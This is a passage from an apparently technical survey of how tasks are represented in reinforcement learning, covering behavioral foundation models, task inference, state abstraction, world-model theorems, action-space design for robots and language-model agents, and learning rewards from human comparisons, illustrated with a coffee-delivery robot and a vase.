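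The same method can control a simulated humanoid. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) adds a term to FB training that keeps the policies close to unlabelled recordings of human movement. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the resulting model, Motivo, can imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward without further training. To switch between these tasks, the designer changes only z. But Motivo's observations cover only its own body, so no z could make it fetch coffee.

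During training, the agent practises on task vectors that are usually drawn at random. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these are useless, because they reward combinations of features that no behaviour can influence much. Take the discounted feature totals of all possible policies, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be their variances along independent directions. For a random z of length 1, the average variance of the return across policies is

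(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

If policies differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the result is 0.1 for 50 features and 0.01 for 500. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return, so the agent has little to learn from. Bendib and colleagues instead add up the discounted features over stretches of recorded behaviour, scale each total to length 1 and use it as a task vector. This raised performance by 20% on average.

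A search over task vectors can also find many different ways of doing the same task well, which could help, for example, a robot that has damaged a leg. On tasks with rare rewards, the search over z in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) found varied and successful policies, while methods that searched the weights of a policy network found almost none.

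### Turning a reward into a vector

When a reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features, the agent has to choose an approximation. This step is called task inference, and the usual method is ordinary least squares, which picks the z that minimises

E[(r(s) − φ(s) · z)²]

The solution is z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr]. If training has scaled B so that E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, this is the FB formula z = E[rB]. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that, for a given set of features, acting optimally for the approximate reward gives the best average performance on white-noise rewards, which have an independent random value in each state.

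Designers rarely write rewards that resemble white noise, and they often give only a few states a high reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, object that least squares fits the many ordinary states by sacrificing accuracy on the few important ones, and can even reverse their order.

Suppose the coffee robot has a single feature, which is 2 at the desk, 1 on the 20 nearest squares and 0 on the other 87. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the desk and −0.2 for each step on the nearby squares, where people are working. If every square is equally common in the data, least squares gives

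z = (2 × 1 − 20 × 0.2)/(2² + 20 × 1²) ≈ −0.083

The approximate reward is lowest at the desk, so the robot stays away. With any positive z, the robot would have gone to the desk, where the reward would soon have outweighed the small penalties on the way.

Tu and colleagues analyse the loss from following π̂, the best policy for an approximate reward r̂, when the true reward is r and its best policy is π*. Since π* cannot beat π̂ under r̂, any advantage it has under r must come from the difference between the two rewards. This leads to the bound

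loss ≤ ‖M^π̂ − M^π*‖₁ × ‖r̂ − r‖∞

The first factor measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits, and the second is the largest error in the reward. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. An approximate reward can therefore be quite wrong and still produce the right behaviour, but least squares minimizes only the error in the reward.

The first factor is unknown, because the agent doesn't have the best policy yet. Tu and colleagues use a substitute based on the observation that good policies spend more time in high-reward states. They divide the states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and minimise

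log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λE[(φ(s) · z − φ(s) · z_LS)²]

The first two terms widen the gap between the lowest approximate rewards in G and the highest in N. The third term keeps z close to the least-squares solution z_LS. In the desk example, the first two terms decrease as z grows, so with a small enough λ the method makes z positive and the robot goes to the desk.

The new vectors improved a humanoid's performance on 42 of 45 tasks, and each took less than two seconds to compute. Tu and colleagues also found that adding features can make least squares much worse. In one maze, its success rate fell from 74% with 50 features to 9% with 500, while the new method's fell only from 88% to 80%. Being able to express more rewards exactly is thus of little use if the agent picks the wrong vector. However, the new method requires choosing λ, which must be small for tasks with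 rare rewards and large for tasks with rewards everywhere. The link between the order of rewards and the best policy's visits has also been observed but not proved.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, correct z in another way, by adjusting it to increase an estimate of the return of π_z. They estimate this return without running π_z, by weighting the recorded rewards by how much more often π_z would visit each state than the recorded behaviour did. F and B already contain an estimate of this ratio, (1 − γ)E[F] · B(s), where the expectation is over starting points.

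### Policies that take the reward's weights as input

A simpler approach gives the vector of weights to an ordinary policy and value network as input. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) does this for rewards made of several components, such as progress, speed and energy use. The agent learns a policy π(a | s, w) and values Q(s, a, w), where w contains the component weights.

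The agent always acts on the designer's normal weights, but it stores the components of each reward separately. When it learns from a stored step, it uses the normal weights about half the time. Otherwise it multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and recomputes the reward. This is like relabelling a failed attempt with a different goal, except that it changes the reward weights. With normal weights of (1, −0.3), the coffee robot would train with breakage weights from −0.075 to −1.2, some of which favour the short route and some the safe one.

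Successor features combine the predictions with the weights only in a final multiplication, so if the predictions are exact, the computed value of a stored policy is exact for any weights. A reward-conditioned network takes the weights as an input, so it has to generalise from the weights it was trained on and has no comparable guarantee for others. However, its reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The components can be combined by any formula with adjustable settings, such as one that rewards speed only above a certain level of safety.

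The two approaches also differ in purpose. Nauman and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance on the original task, and practising with other weights improved it by about 10% across 23 simulated control tasks. Being able to change the weights afterwards was a by-product, and it was limited because all the agent's experience came from pursuing the normal reward. When the agent also explored with other weights, its behaviour became easier to adjust, but it performed worse on the original task.

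## The view that the choice of states and model does much of the work

A reward function, a formula, a goal or a task vector can refer to the vase only if the robot's states, propositions or features record it. On this view, the designer's choice of states is therefore part of the task representation. A robot that senses only its position cannot learn to deliver coffee reliably, however carefully the designer sets the reward.

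The choice also affects how fast an agent learns. Adding ten on–off facts to the state, such as whether each of ten lights is on, would raise the number of states in the coffee grid from 432 to 442,368. An agent that learns a separate value for each state would have to learn the way to the desk again for every combination of lights.

State abstraction merges states that differ only in irrelevant information. Walsh, Li and Littman point out in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that agents that ignore such information usually find solutions faster. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires an abstraction to still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and shorten planning or learning.

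### Which details a state can leave out

Li, Walsh and Littman analysed five conditions for merging states in 2006, according to *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024). One of the strictest is bisimulation. In the definition that Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) give in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, an agent may merge states s₁ and s₂ if, for every action a,

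r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a), and

P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every group C of merged states,

where P(C | s, a) is the chance of arriving somewhere in C. Merged states must therefore give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. The coffee robot can ignore the lights, even if they go on and off at random, because they affect neither its rewards nor its movements.

Under the obvious reward, the robot can also ignore the vase, which leaves 216 states. Bisimulation preserves the value of every policy that acts on the merged states, and the best of these policies is also optimal in the full environment. The second condition doesn't involve the reward, so the same groups remain valid for any new reward that is equal across merged states, such as a bonus for visiting the printer. A penalty for breaking the vase differs between merged states, so the robot needs all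 432 states again.

A looser condition merges states in which each action has the same optimal value, the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the robot has coffee and a clear path to the desk. One square is three to the left of the desk and two above it, and another is two to the left and three above. From either square, moving right or down allows delivery on step 5, for a return of 0.656, and moving left or up delays it to step 7, for a return of 0.531, so the robot can merge the two squares. Bisimulation keeps them separate because three moves right and two down deliver the coffee from the first square but not from the second.

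Even with the penalty for breakage, this condition lets the robot ignore the vase once the robot is near the desk and far from the vase, since no good route leads back to the vase. The abstraction preserves the best action and its value, but not enough information to predict where the robot will go. If the designer moves the desk, the robot may need different actions in two merged squares.

An even looser abstraction merges all states that share an optimal action. The coffee robot then needs only four groups, one for each direction. This preserves optimal behaviour, but the robot can no longer tell whether the desk is one step away or ten, and almost any change to the reward can make a group invalid. Learning also becomes unreliable. If the robot has mostly tried moving left near the desk and moving right far from it, moving left can have the higher average return in a group even though moving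 right is better in every square.

Both looser conditions depend on optimal values or actions, which the agent does not know until it has solved the task. Bisimulation depends only on rewards and transitions, but it usually merges fewer states.

### Models that only need to give the right values

Similar choices arise when an agent learns a model of its environment. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous because researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other systems. Among other distinctions, he separates models that predict future observations from models that predict how a compact internal state will change. For a coffee robot with a camera, a model that predicts observations has to predict whole images, including the lights and the view from the window. That takes a lot of computation,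 but the images show the vase even if no reward has depended on it yet.

The value equivalence principle, which Huang and colleagues credit to Grimm and colleagues (2020), asks for much less. A model with rewards r̂ and transition probabilities p̂ only has to satisfy

Σₐ π(a | s)[r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)v(s′)] = Σₐ π(a | s)[r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)v(s′)]

for a chosen set of policies π and value functions v. In other words, it must give the same Bellman updates as the real environment.

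Such a model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, and their values are 0.4 and 0.8. A model in which the lift always goes to a third floor with a value of 0.6 gives the same update. If a new task changes the values of the first two floors to 0 and the value of the third to 1, the model predicts a value of 1, but the true average is 0.

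Adding more value functions to the set rules out such errors. Suppose the set contains, for each state, a value function that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If it also contains the zero function and policies that try every action, the model must get every reward and transition probability right. The range of tasks therefore determines how accurate the model has to be.

### Learning a state by predicting its own future

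An agent can also learn its own compact state. An encoder e turns each observation oₜ into a short vector, and a predictor f estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. Training minimises

E‖f(e(oₜ), aₜ) − e(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent never has to reproduce an image, and training discourages the encoder from recording unpredictable details, such as randomly flickering lights.

The encoder can collapse and return the same vector for every observation. The prediction is then always perfect, but the vector is useless. A common remedy is to compute the target e(oₜ₊₁) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as in the training of forward–backward representations. This makes collapse less likely, although an encoder that returns a constant vector still has an error of zero.

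Another remedy is to make the vector predict the reward as well as the next state. These two requirements closely match the two conditions for bisimulation. The remedy fails if every recorded reward is zero, for instance because the robot never delivered any coffee, since merging all states into one then satisfies both conditions. Nothing in training pushes the encoder to distinguish the desk from the vase until some reward depends on the difference.

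### Coarser states for longer skills

Huang and colleagues train an agent to predict the next abstract state and the reward for each skill, a learned routine that lasts several steps. In their version of bisimulation, two histories may count as the same state if the same skills are available after both, and each skill has the same expected reward and the same chance of ending in each abstract state. Both quantities are discounted, so an ending after τ steps has weight γ^τ.

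They prove that when an agent chains its skills into longer ones, every valid merger of states remains valid and others may become possible. In their example, a driver deciding whether to turn left needs to know which lane the car is in, but a driver who treats the whole trip to the shop as a single skill needs only a rough location.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues limited how many bits the abstract state could hold while a simulated four-legged robot found its way through a maze. As they tightened the limit, agents with 5-step skills began to fail first and agents with 20-step skills last. With 20-step skills, a 56-bit state explained 98% of the variation in the robot's position, compared with 90% for a 121-bit state with 5-step skills. States for longer skills held less information about the speeds of the robot's joints.

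In this system, the goal is given only to the part that predicts rewards and not to the encoder, so if training fully succeeds, the abstraction is a valid bisimulation for every goal used in training. A coffee robot trained this way would keep track of the vase if the reward for at least one training goal depended on it. In exchange, the method gives up some performance. Across six navigation and manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 60% of trials on average, while the best method without a model succeeded in 71%.

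### When to add detail

An agent can also start with a coarse abstraction and refine it as it learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and transitions. If γ = 0.9, the learning error is 0.01 and the abstraction error is 0.05, the bound is 0.6, and further practice cannot reduce it below 0.5. Rosas's rule is to switch to a finer abstraction once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

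Rate–distortion theory, which studies how much information a compressed message must keep for a given level of accuracy, supplies the series of abstractions. The method minimises

I(S̄; S) + λI(Ā; S, A | S̄) + βD

where S̄ and Ā are the abstract state and action. The first two terms measure how much information they keep about the originals, and D is the average difference between each state–action pair and the one that stands for it. Raising β gives finer abstractions.

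Rosas tested the method on small problems that a computer can store as tables. In a grid with four rooms, exact bisimulation could not merge any states, but the adaptive method found an optimal policy with the equivalent of 32% of the original state–action pairs. In a taxi problem, it needed 16%. The adaptive method can reduce problems this much because it allows errors that don't change the best policy, while bisimulation preserves every value. However, D depends on the reward, so a new reward may require different groups.

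### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces one side of the dispute to Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to what it senses.

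Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the 1970 theorem counts even a policy that always takes the same action as a model. They prove a stronger result with these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and chooses each action from its history and its goal, without randomising.
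- A goal is a sequence of at most n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must hold now, at the next step or eventually.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

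The estimation procedure asks the agent to bet. Suppose part of the floor is slippery, and moving right from a certain square succeeds with an unknown probability P. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Move up first, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Move down first, then try it ten times and succeed more than k times.

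The robot's first move shows which bet its policy favours. If P = 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is about 65% and the chance of more than seven is about 38%. A perfect agent therefore moves down when k is 6 or less and up when k is 7 or more, and the researcher estimates P as 7/10. The researcher needs only the first move for each k, so the robot doesn't have to carry out any of the attempts. A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it might switch at any k from 6 to 8.

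Ten attempts correspond to a goal with 21 subgoals. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.7, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.15, and this bound falls to about 0.015 for goals with 2,001 subgoals. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about their environment. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model, because to reach a state on the next step it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bound on the probabilities.

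They also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also takes the list of states as given, so a designer cannot use it to decide which distinctions the states should include.

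The coffee robot's environment doesn't meet the assumptions, because once the robot has broken the vase, it can never return to a state in which the vase is whole. Many of the accidents designers worry about are irreversible too. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an action breaks something 1% of the time, the error bound is about 0.01 even for an agent that handles goals with 201 subgoals at δ = 0.1. That is as large as the probability itself, so the recovered model could omit the danger entirely.

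Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot observe the whole state. He also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough. His result for partial observation holds even for an agent that observes nothing. After its first move, such an agent can achieve the goals by moving at random, because there is no time limit. But the best first move still depends on the true probabilities, because the goals are defined in terms of the true states. If they were defined only in terms of what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing those probabilities.

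Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that an agent succeed on every goal with a limit on its average failure. He also proves that an agent with partial observations needs memory. If two histories give clearly different probabilities for the outcomes of the tests the agent has to predict, an agent that does well must remember which history occurred, such as whether it visited the coffee machine. But no theorem of this kind, Nayebi adds, can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If none of the goals depends on the vase, an agent can do perfectly without tracking it.

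Both extensions still concern agents that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the goals in the original theorem unnatural and study a policy that is optimal for only one reward. With n states and m actions, such a policy reveals n log₂ m bits about the environment, assuming all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. For 432 states and four actions, that is 864 bits, exactly enough to write down the policy. A general environment of that size has 744,768 independent transition probabilities, so an agent trained on one reward may contain very little of the information it would need for another.

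Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study agents between these extremes. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves a set of intended results, such as picking up any uncovered block, must have a model of the transitions involved but need not model everything else. In simulated tabletop tasks, they use a language model to predict the results of only the actions likely to work in the current situation. The robot had fewer possibilities to search and earned higher rewards than when it planned with a full model.

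## How the choice of actions changes a task

After choosing the states and the reward, the designer still has to choose which actions the agent can take. The coffee robot has so far moved one square at a time. It could instead set the force of each motor, or pick from a few longer skills such as "fetch the coffee". Changing the actions keeps the goal the same but changes the learning problem, and sometimes changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

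### Twelve moves or three skills

The safe route takes 12 moves. Suppose the designer gives the robot three skills that cover it:

| Skill | Where it can start | Where it ends | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | anywhere before the vase | the coffee machine | 2 |
| Go round | the coffee machine | beyond the vase | 6 |
| Deliver | anywhere beyond the vase | the desk | 4 |

A robot that chooses moves at random follows this exact route once in 4¹² attempts, or about 16.8 million. If it chooses among the three skills at random, it gets the order right once in 3³ = 27 attempts, even if every skill is always available. Skills also speed up learning from success. In basic Q-learning, each successful run passes the value of the delivery back by one decision, so this value reaches the start after 12 runs with single moves and three with skills.

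The choice of actions also changes the effect of discounting. If the designer applies γ = 0.9 to each decision, the safe route returns 0.9² = 0.81 instead of 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. Now suppose she adds a fourth skill that goes from the coffee machine straight across the vase's square. The short route then also takes three decisions and returns 0.81, so discounting no longer favors it. With a penalty c for breaking the vase, the short route returns 0.81 − 0.9c, so any penalty above zero makes the safe route better, whereas with single moves the penalty had to exceed about 0.226.

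To keep the original task, the designer must discount by the number of moves each skill takes. The safe route then returns 0.9² × 0.9⁶ × 0.9³ = 0.9¹¹, as before. The last exponent is 3 because the reward arrives on the fourth move of the last skill.

With only the three original skills, the robot cannot break the vase, so a reward of 1 for a delivery is enough. The designer has prevented the breakage through the choice of actions. But if somebody moves the vase onto the path that "go round" follows, the robot will break it on every delivery, because it has no other way to reach the desk.

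### Options

The standard formal account of such skills comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a skill an option and define it by three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option can start;
- a policy π, which chooses the moves while the option runs;
- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option ends on reaching state s.

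In the options framework, a single move is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between moves and longer skills in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the framework the most widely used formalism for actions that last several steps.

An MDP with a fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. The best value of starting option o in state s is

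Q(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)]

where k is the number of steps the option takes and s′ is the state in which it ends. The factor γᵏ is the correction that the coffee robot needed. With this change, the usual planning and learning algorithms still work.

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. There were eight options, two for each room, and each took the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single moves extended the correct values by one square per pass, while planning with the options covered all four rooms in two passes. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed single moves, because the options led only to hallways.

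Options can never raise the best possible return, since the agent could make the same moves one at a time. They only help it find a good policy sooner, and a large set can slow planning down. An agent can also get a lower return by finishing an option after a better choice has appeared, so Sutton and colleagues let it interrupt an option whenever switching has a higher value.

An agent that learns when its options should end often shortens them until each lasts a single step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *EASpace* that a long option can never have a higher value than the best single move, so learning does not favor long options. They turn each existing skill into several actions of fixed length and give the agent a bonus that grows with the action's length. This bonus does not have the potential-based form guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so if it is too large,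 the agent may prefer a long detour.

### Torques, joints and hands

The designer of a robot arm faces a similar choice. The most basic action is a torque, the turning force at each joint. Alternatively, the policy can choose a target and leave the torques to a hand-written controller, which often works like a spring and a damper:

τ = K(q* − q) + D(v* − v)

Here τ is the torque, q and v are the joint's current angle and speed, q* and v* are the targets, and K and D set the stiffness and damping.

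In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train over 250 agents, each using one of 13 kinds of action. One kind set torque. The other 12 set a position or a speed, for the joints or for the hand, and expressed it in one of three ways: as an absolute value, as a change from the arm's measured state, or as a change from the previous target. The agents learned in simulation to reach a point or push a box. For each task and kind of action, the researchers then ran the best three of five policies on a real arm with seven joints.

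| Action | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Joint position | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% |
| Joint position, as a change from the measured one | 100% | 86% | 99% | 48% |
| Hand speed | 100% | 43% | 99% | 73% |
| Hand position | 99% | 25% | 100% | 57% |
| Torque | 100% | 64% | 40% | not run |

These differences were hard to foresee from the simulation. Policies that set absolute joint positions had learned to output sudden jumps, which violated the real arm's motion limits on every step. The arm's safety software smoothed these commands, so the arm moved differently from the simulated one. When Aljalbout and colleagues added part of this software to the simulation, learning became much worse. They attribute this to a violation of the Markov property, since the software's effect depends on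 earlier commands, which the agent did not observe.

Agents that controlled torques learned the reaching task faster than any others, but did not learn to push reliably with the same amount of training. Their movements were so jerky that the researchers considered them unsafe near a table. Controlling the hand made pushing easier to learn in simulation, probably because the task is about positions on a table, but controlling joint speeds worked best on the real arm. The comparison covers only one arm and two tasks, and the researchers had first trained more than 20,000 other agents to tune the set-up.

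A larger study tested robots that learned by imitation. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained over 500 models and ran them more than 13,000 times on real robots. The tasks included touching a cube, placing a cup on a plate and passing a cube between two arms. The researchers compared joint with hand positions, and absolute positions with relative movements. They also tried two training methods: regression, which predicts one movement directly, and flow matching, which can represent several good ways of moving. The average scores, which give partial credit for progress and include ten simulated tasks, were:

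| Training method | Hand, absolute | Hand, relative | Joint, absolute | Joint, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Relative movements had the higher average in every comparison, although absolute positions did as well or better on a few individual tasks. Joint actions did better than hand actions overall, and the gap grew with more demonstrations and longer training.

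How well relative movements work depends on what each position is measured from. The models predict a "chunk" of up to 60 positions at once, covering two seconds. If each position is relative to the one before it, errors add up along the chunk. Feng and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this multiplies the total error by about (2k + 1)/π for a chunk of k positions, or about 39 when k = 60. If every position is relative to the arm's state at the start of the chunk, the errors stay separate and the factor is 1. On real robots, measuring from the start of the chunk scored about 10% higher on average. Relative movements also worked best when the robot carried out only one second of each chunk before observing again, while absolute positions worked best with the full two seconds.

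Hand actions had an advantage when one model had to control two different arms, and when the researchers adapted a model that others had trained on robot data. "Move the hand five centimetres left" means the same for any arm, while "turn the second joint by ten degrees" can move two arms differently. However, both arms had six joints, and the second arm performed only the cube-touching task. Feng and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

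Feng and colleagues trained their models on demonstrations, so their study cannot show which actions help an agent explore. It compares how well a network copies and executes demonstrations expressed as joint positions or hand positions, absolute or relative, and it leaves out torques. In reinforcement learning, the choice of actions also determines what the agent tries and therefore what it can learn from. The smaller study by Aljalbout and colleagues is better evidence about learning by trial and error. Both studies found that relative positions work better than absolute ones on a real arm.

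### Tokens, messages and tool calls

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A designer who trains it as an agent can define an action as a token, a message, or a tool call, such as a web search or a command to run a program. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that if each action is a whole message, a conversation of several turns becomes an ordinary MDP with one decision per message.

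The choice of actions matters because the reward often arrives only at the end of a task, and the training algorithm has to determine which actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites programming agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs the model several times on the same prompt and compares each run's reward with the group's average. It then gives every token in a run the same credit, so one wrong tool call on turn 3 can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

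Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate values at intermediate steps. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that these values are harder to estimate when each token is an action, because a step within a message adds one token to the state, while a step between messages can add a whole web page.

The choice of actions also changes the effect of discounting. Suppose an agent writes 64 messages of 200 tokens each and receives a reward at the end. With γ = 0.99 per message, the reward is scaled by 0.99⁶³, or about 0.53, at the first message. With γ = 0.99 per token, it is scaled by about 10⁻⁵⁶ at the first token, so the agent learns nothing about how to begin. Li and colleagues therefore had to set γ to 1 for tokens, while 0.99 worked well for messages.

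In their experiments, treating messages as actions raised the average reward on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 2.90 to 3.74 with the larger of two models. In a simulated online shop, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *VETTA* that whether messages or tokens work better as actions depends on the task. On Sokoban with a reward only for success, message-level training solved 78% of puzzles and token-level training solved 35%. In the online shop, token-level training did slightly better with a small model.

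Chen and colleagues combine the two. The credit for token j of message k is

Aₖⱼ = Aₖ + α(aₖⱼ − āₖ)

where Aₖ is the message's credit, aₖⱼ is the token's own credit, āₖ is the average of aₖⱼ over the message, and α is a setting. If a message has a credit of 0.5 and its three tokens have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, then with α = 1 the tokens receive 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. Their average is still 0.5, so the message level decides how good the message was and the token level decides which parts of it mattered. In the online shop, this method succeeded in 72.8% of trials, compared with 55.0% when the researchers added the two credits without subtracting the average. The combined method did best on all four benchmarks, but the researchers used a different α for some of them, from 0.25 to 3. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) similarly fixes the credit for each action before dividing it among the tokens.

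A message can also mix reasoning with the command that the environment carries out. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticises the usual practice of weighting reasoning and command tokens equally. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), tool-call tokens sometimes received negative credit on average, which discourages a model from using tools at all. The paper proposes raising a negative average to zero while keeping the differences between good and bad calls.

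*TACO* (2026) gives each tool call its own reward by checking the agent's answer before and after the call. If cropping an image turns a wrong answer into a right one, *TACO* rewards the crop. This works for tools that gather information, but a call that books a train would need a different test because its effect is a booking, not a change in the agent's answer.

The amount of work in a tool call also varies. *RecreationWorld* (2026) notes that a message can contain no tool calls or several, and that one call to a command line can carry out many operations. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), agents controlled a computer through separate click and typing functions, through a single function with many settings, or by writing short programs. Programs, which can contain loops and so might save decisions, gave the shortest runs for four models, including GPT-6 Astra, but the longest for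 two others. One of these two, Qwen3.5, needed about 38 decisions per task with programs and about 8 with separate functions. The three interfaces differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

The interface may affect success less than it affects the number of decisions. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared agents that operated software through its screen with agents that sent it text commands. Success rates and other scores differed by at most four points, and the agents using the screen did better in two of four competitions. Both interfaces offered the same operations, so the result does not cover a command line with operations the screen lacks.

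## The view that the task should be learned from human judgement

The designer of the coffee robot has to say in advance what counts as success, whether she writes a reward, a formula, a goal or a task vector. Supporters of reward learning argue that people recognise good behaviour more reliably than they can write a rule for it, so the agent should infer the objective from their judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can see whether it has succeeded, but it is hard to write a formula for success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. The researchers spent less than an hour comparing 900 pairs of short clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

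### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. As Skalse and colleagues explain, the algorithm does this by assuming a model of how the expert plans. The simplest model is that the expert always acts optimally. Suppose a person always steers the coffee robot round the vase. If a delivery is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the algorithm can infer that the penalty for a breakage is more than about 0.226, but not whether it is 0.3 or 3.

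Another common model allows for mistakes. The expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(βA\*(s, a)), where A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here V\* is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q\* is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A\* = Q\* − V\*, is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. A larger β means the expert chooses the best action more often.

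Mistakes then become informative, because people make serious ones less often. Suppose the person chooses between the two whole routes in this way, with β = 10. With a penalty of 0.3 in mind, she takes the safe route 63% of the time, and with a penalty of 0.7, she takes it 97% of the time. But a more careful person, with a penalty of 0.3 and a β of about 64, would also take it 97% of the time. So the algorithm has to assume something about how careful people are to work out what they want.

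### Comparisons

A person can teach an agent a task without being able to demonstrate it, provided they can say which of two attempts is better. This helps with tasks such as a backflip on one leg, which most people can't do. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a neural network called the reward model predicts the rewards from which the agent learns. While the agent trains, the algorithm shows a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model learns from the person's answers. The algorithm chooses pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

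To connect answers to rewards, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

For example, suppose many people compare clips of the coffee robot. In clip A it delivers coffee and leaves the vase whole, in B it delivers coffee but breaks the vase, and in C it does nothing. People prefer A to C 73% of the time and A to B 90% of the time. Under the model, the difference between two totals is the logarithm of the odds, so A is worth ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than C and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 more than B. If C has a total of 0, then A has 1 and B has −1.2. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer no coffee to coffee with a broken vase about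 77% of the time, although nobody has compared those two clips.

The designer does not have to choose the penalty for breaking the vase. The penalty is inferred from how often people's answers differ, so its accuracy depends on the assumption that people disagree less when more is at stake.

Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People have to keep answering while the agent learns. In a test with simulated answers collected only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

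### A written reward as a clue

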